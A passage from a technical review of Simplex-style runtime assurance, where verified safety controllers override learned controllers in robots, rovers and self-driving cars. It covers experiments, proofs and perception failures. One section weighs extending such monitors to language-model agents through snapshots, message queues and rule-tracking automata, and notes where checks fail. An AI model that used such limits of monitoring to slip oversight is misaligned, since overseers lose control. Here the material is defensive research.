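The proof still needs a bound on the model error inside the patch. Let V be the squared distance to the target, measured on the scale the matrix inequalities provide. In each period the control law shrinks V by a factor α, which is less than 1, while the model error can add back up to some amount c:

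V(next) ≤ αV + c.

V therefore settles at or below c/(1 − α). If α is 0.9, this limit is ten times c, the most that one period's error can add to V. If the limit is too high, the proof cannot show that the plant returns to the student's region. Mao and colleagues concede that the error bound may fail in conditions like natural disasters and snow squalls. They add a mechanism that estimates the error and computes a command to compensate for it. This mechanism has the same weakness as L1 control when the actuators have no force to spare.

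The experimental results are good. Cao and colleagues trained a student in simulation to balance a pole on a cart, then tested it on a cart with friction outside the training range. After two to five more episodes, the protected student had stayed within its safety region, while an unprotected student that was also still learning had left it. They also pre-trained a student to walk a four-legged robot at 0.6 m/s, then commanded a real robot to walk at 0.35 m/s. The student broke the safety limits when it controlled the robot alone, and so did a copy that kept learning without a teacher for twenty 15-second episodes. With the teacher, the robot stayed within its limits from the first episode. After twenty episodes, or five minutes, the student could walk the robot safely with the teacher switched off.

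Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on a real robot by kicking it, pushing it from the side, dropping a load of about 1.8 kg on its back and causing a computer fault that blocked its commands. The robot stayed safe through the combinations they tried. In a simulation with uneven ground and unexpected ice, a Neural Simplex robot hit an obstacle and a robot using another runtime-assurance design fell. Real-DRL finished the course in 45.3 seconds, compared with 55.5 seconds for its teacher alone. In a simulated cart-pole test, the teacher rarely had to step in after 50 episodes. These tests show that the design can survive severe disturbances, but they do not establish that the model error stayed within the bound during those disturbances.

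Takeovers can also interfere with learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a paper co-authored by Sha, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that when a safety controller replaces several different unsafe commands with the same safe one, the learner can't tell which of them was worse. They instead blend the two controllers' commands, giving the safety controller more weight as the margin shrinks and full control at the edge. Both blending and ordinary Simplex prevented every violation on a simulated cart-pole and a glucose-control task. On a simulated drone with twelve state variables, the blended version had no violations, while the Simplex version learned almost nothing and averaged 50 violations per training run, still far fewer than the 2,437 averaged by an unprotected learner. The drone result shows that a fallback can be called certified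 and still be insufficient on a harder plant.

### Safety limits set by experiment

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues describe two machines they built, whose safety depends partly on measurement. Each runs its neural network and safety software in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a fault or cyberattack in the network's virtual machine cannot reach the safety controller.

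Nesti and colleagues first tested an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, which has four state variables, and used the usual ellipsoid to approximate the recoverable region. They left out the one-step prediction that the guarantee requires, because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. The full control loop took up to 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond period. They varied the model's parameters by 5% and sampled the ellipsoid's boundary without finding an unrecoverable state, but they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

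The second machine, a wheeled rover that follows a corridor, has no computed recoverable region. A laser scanner measures the distance ahead and to either side. As obstacles get closer, the safety controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops the rover until a person restarts it. Nesti and colleagues chose the distances that trigger these steps by experiment, because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. The rover stopped in time when they drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safety controller commanded a stop within 0.1 seconds.

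They kept the side distances short because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and longer ones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. That makes the rover's safety depend on the network's behaviour, which Simplex is supposed to avoid. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more but finished the course without a collision. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one run in one corridor.

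### Can Simplex cover open-ended tasks?

The rover has no full model of its dangers, but its distance to the nearest wall is measurable, and it is safe when it stands still. Simplex needs a measurable state, a model that predicts the next state, a precise definition of unsafe and a fallback that works in time. A language-model agent, which uses a language model to choose actions such as sending messages or changing files, meets these requirements only in part. None of the experiments above involved such an agent, so the case for or against extending Simplex to one rests on argument rather than experiment.

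Software can read the files on a disk and the messages waiting to be sent more exactly than a robot can measure its position. But the harm a message causes may depend on what the recipient already knows or will do with it, which the software cannot observe.

We can predict how deleting a file will change a disk, but not how a message will affect a person, and nobody can supply a bound on that error like the one in Real-DRL's proof. A safety margin can cover the short distance a car moves between checks, but no margin protects against a single command that wipes a disk. The decision module therefore has to judge every command before it runs, or the agent must lack permission to do such damage.

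Simplex needs a definition of "unsafe" that its decision module can check. A short program can test whether a robot is more than 1 m from its path, or whether a message is addressed to someone outside the company. It is much harder to define whether a message is misleading. Sha's sorting example works because checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it, but checking a message for deception may take as much knowledge as writing it. If a second language model does the checking, the decision module is no longer verified.

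Stopping is often a safe fallback for a rover, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. No fallback can recall a message once someone has read it.

The best argument for extending Simplex starts with actions that can be undone. If the system takes a snapshot before the agent changes any files, a small verified program can restore it. The recoverable region then contains every state that the snapshot can reverse. The system could also hold outgoing messages in a queue, which would leave time to stop them before delivery.

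Some rules about an agent's history can also be made precise. Shielding, a related method that draws on Simplex, overrides a learning program's unsafe actions. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends shielding to rules about sequences of events. An example would be "never send anything outside the company after opening a confidential file". A simple automaton can track whether the agent has opened such a file and whether it has broken the rule. Once the automaton's state is included in the system's state, any state in which the rule has been broken can be treated as an ordinary unsafe state. RECREG trains a backup policy to avoid such states and allows an action only if the backup could then keep the risk below a set threshold.

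Goodall and Belardinelli prove their guarantees for environments with finitely many states and actions. The guarantee holds from the start of training if the probabilities of each action's outcomes are known, but becomes statistical if the program has to estimate them from data. A total risk of 1% over 1,000 actions allows each action a risk of only 1 in 100,000, and confirming that by trial alone would take about 300,000 trials without a violation. Their experiments support the theory in small environments and show fewer violations in larger ones, where the guarantee depends on a well-calibrated learned model. An agent that can write any message is much further from meeting these conditions.

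Simplex can prevent only some of the errors made by robots that take spoken or written instructions. It can limit the speed of such a robot's arm and keep it away from people, whatever the language model commands. But if someone asks for their medicine and the robot gently hands them the wrong bottle, it has broken none of those limits. To prevent that, the decision module would have to identify the bottle, probably using a learned vision system.

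## What crash reports, sensor data and simulation show about perception errors

The medicine bottle is an extreme case of a general problem. Every decision module depends on sensors and the software that interprets them for information about the machine's surroundings. If they miss the obstacle in the braking example, even a correct switching rule has no distance to test, so the module leaves the advanced controller in charge until the car hits the obstacle.

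### Noise and missed objects

A slightly inaccurate sensor causes little trouble if engineers know how large its error can be. The car travelling at 15 m/s has to start braking 16.5 m from the obstacle. A sensor that can overestimate distances by 10 cm plus 5% may report 17.4 m at that point, so the decision module should switch at that reading. The car will usually brake a little early as a result. But if the software misses the obstacle, a margin can't help because there is no reported distance to add it to.

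Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general limit of this kind. They treat classical Simplex as the special case in which the decision module knows the state exactly. Take a command that is safe on an empty road and unsafe on a blocked one. Let β be the chance that the module rejects it on the empty road, and α the chance that it accepts it on the blocked road. Let δ measure how well the sensors tell the two roads apart, from 0 if the readings look the same to 1 if they never overlap. Then

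α + β + δ ≥ 1.

When the software misses the obstacle and reports the same thing for the blocked road as for the empty one, δ is 0. A module that rejects the command at most 1% of the time on the empty road will then accept it at least 99% of the time on the blocked one. A better switching rule can't change this, so either the car has to drive slowly enough to be safe on both roads, or engineers have to add a source of information that distinguishes them.

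Even ordinary noise becomes more dangerous if the advanced controller can keep proposing unsafe commands. Wan and colleagues calculate that if noise gives each unsafe command an independent 5% chance of passing the check, at least one of ten will pass 40% of the time, and at least one of fifty will pass 92% of the time. They recommend that the module first work out every state consistent with the readings, then accept only commands that are safe in all of them, so that repeated attempts don't increase the risk.

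This method needs a reliable bound on the error, which is hard to get for a neural network. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) learned one from data in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. They simulated cars that use neural networks to keep to their lane and judge the distance to the vehicle ahead. A second network estimated the range of possible true states behind each reading, and the controller acted on the riskiest state in that range. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios where the uncorrected car had become unsafe, and those 33 drives took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to errors outside the learned range. In one of their bad-weather scenes, the vision system did not detect a vehicle at all.

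Engineers also have to balance missed dangers against false alarms, as Jäger and colleagues did when their robot estimated the path's curvature over a longer stretch. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety architecture for autonomous racing cars, rates missed obstacles as a highly critical failure but warns that false alarms can make a car behave erratically as it tries to avoid an obstacle that isn't there.

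### Four fatal crashes

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, a paper co-authored by Sha, list four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated:

- Near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, the system did not detect a truck in the car's path.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.
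- In Mountain View, California, in the same month, the system did not detect a crash attenuator, a barrier that cushions impacts.
- In a crash in March 2019, the system did not detect a white semi-trailer.

The list shows that automated driving systems can miss objects as large as a truck. It can't show how often this happens, or whether missed obstacles cause more deaths than other faults. Bansal and colleagues included only fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and left out sixteen others that they say seem to follow the same pattern. They also warn that the missed detections did not necessarily cause the crashes. None of this tests Simplex, but the Tempe crash bears on where a safety check should get its data. The software detected the pedestrian and then discarded the result, so a decision module that relied on its final list of obstacles would have missed the pedestrian too.

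### A second check for obstacles

Perception Simplex therefore gives the safety software its own way of finding obstacles. The ordinary driving software, with its neural networks, drives the car. A simpler program reads the car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and works as follows:

1. In each direction, it starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground, and works upwards.
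2. It calculates the slope between each point and the next. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it treats the upper point, and every point above that, as part of an obstacle.
3. It groups these points into obstacles and checks whether the neural network has reported something in the same place.
4. If the network has missed an obstacle, it works out whether the car could hit it in the time the car needs to stop. If so, it brakes.

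The program detects obstacles but never identifies them. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a car can avoid collisions if it detects which areas are blocked, even without identifying what is blocking them. A pedestrian whose label keeps changing would still count as an obstacle.

Because the method is geometric, it is also possible to prove what it detects. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, the program always finds it. The gaps between beams widen with distance, so obstacles further away must be taller for detection to be guaranteed. With the LiDAR on Waymo's self-driving cars, half a metre is tall enough anywhere within the sensor's 75 m range. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which at 75 m means a little under 20 cm. The proof allows for bounded noise by calculating how much a small range error, such as 2 cm, can change the slopes.

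### The safe speed

The distance at which detection is certain sets a speed limit. Let D be the distance available for stopping, L the delay before the brakes come on, and a the braking deceleration, as before. The delay adds vL to the usual braking distance, so the fastest safe speed v satisfies

D = vL + v²/(2a).

Solving for v gives

v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues' simulation used a braking deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and an obstacle 0.75 m high, about the height of a sedan's rear. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. These figures imply a stopping distance of about 21 m. The simulated LiDAR had a range of 100 m and could often detect the obstacle from further away, but the proof guarantees detection only at the shorter distance.

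The assumed delay looks too short. In the timing tests, finding obstacles took up to 38 milliseconds, and comparing them with the network's output and choosing a response took up to 10 more. A 48-millisecond delay would lower the speed limit to about 17.4 m/s. The difference is small, but the guarantee is supposed to hold in the worst case.

### Tests on recorded data and in simulation

Bansal and colleagues first ran the obstacle detector on sensor data Waymo had recorded on real roads. They picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, counting each obstacle once per frame. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections, requiring each to cover at least 75% of the obstacle's width and overestimate its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5%. The researchers checked the other 163 cases by hand and found no missed obstacles.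 They judged that Waymo's label was too large or out of place in 153 cases, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two.

That is a good result on real data, but the 7,565 obstacles are not independent trials. The ten split detections, for instance, all came from the same vehicle in consecutive frames. Finding no misses in 16 scenes is still compatible with a miss in about one scene in six. The researchers also made the final judgements on their own method, and they did not count false alarms.

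They then simulated a car, driven by Baidu's Apollo 5.0 software, approaching a stationary vehicle. The car started at one of eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and one of ten distances from 10 to 100 m. For each combination they tested the driving software alone, a car that braked immediately, and Perception Simplex with the obstacle deleted from the network's output. They repeated each test ten times, for a total of 2,400 runs. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, Perception Simplex did as well as immediate braking. Above that speed it crashed more often, though it still stopped safely in some runs.

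Only 300 of the 2,400 runs test the guarantee directly, because only three of the starting speeds are below the limit. The fastest of the three is 15 m/s, so no run started between 15 and 17.71 m/s, where a mistake in the limit would be most likely to show.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles above a set height and obstacles that are moving away, but not a car pulling out or a child running into the road. The crash attenuator was the only fixed obstacle in the four fatal crashes.

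Bad weather lowers the safe speed and can remove the guarantee. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that LiDAR range falls about tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. Haze would cut the simulated sensor's range from 100 m to 10 m and lower the speed limit to about 12 m/s. Dense fog would cut the range to 1 m, but the lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 m from the sensor, so the program would have no ground point to start from and the proof would not apply at any speed. The car must also detect the loss of visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods.

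The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that group points and filter out false alarms, so it does not rule out the possibility that filtering removes a real obstacle.

The safety software can only brake, and it cannot determine whether swerving would be better. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the safety software brakes, which may prevent the collision or soften it. Once the network detects the deer, the safety software stops intervening, even if the car then hits the animal. Hitting the deer may be the best choice if swerving would mean hitting another vehicle, but the same rule means the safety software does not protect against a bad decision about an obstacle the network has detected.

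### Later designs

Two follow-ups from the same group relax the original assumptions. One, *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), adapts the design to air taxis, which stop and hover when the safety software finds a missed obstacle. It replaces the fixed deceleration assumption with an estimate that the control software keeps updating. In a car, this would allow a speed of 17.7 m/s on a dry road and about 14.5 m/s if a wet road reduced braking to 5 m/s². The car would still need to detect the reduced braking before it had to stop.

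The second follow-up tackles unnecessary braking. In 2022 the group had reported that Perception Simplex cost little speed, based on a test in which the car started at 1 m/s, with an obstacle in the next lane and no injected faults. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, ran a harder test in which the driving software missed the obstacle. They let the safety software use the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. Each result in this table comes from ten simulated runs in clear daylight:

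| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When an obstacle was in the car's own lane, no design completed the route, and every run ended with the car crashing or stopping. In a separate simulator, the safety software sent the missed obstacle's location to the route planner so that the planner could steer the car around it. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, succeeding when the planner began to change lanes early enough.

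The improvement comes from trusting part of the neural network. Bansal and colleagues argue that this adds no new assumption in practice, since a car that misjudges its lane is already unsafe, just as a car with faulty brakes is. But their analysis shows that if the network misjudges the lane and misses an obstacle at the same time, the new design is at least as likely to fail as Perception Simplex, and usually more likely. The safety software might calculate that an obstacle straight ahead is in the next lane, and only ease off the accelerator.

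It therefore matters how often the two errors occur together. Bansal and colleagues call lane detection independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. But in their test system, one network does both tasks from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or fog could cause both errors at once. The design also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that a safety case for Simplex must examine everything the two sides share, including sensors, power and processors. The corridor rover of Nesti and colleagues only partly separates the two sides. Its safety software uses only the laser scanner and not the camera, because lighting and perspective make distances from images less reliable. But the rover's neural network also steers using distances from that scanner,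 so a scanner fault could give both controllers wrong distances.
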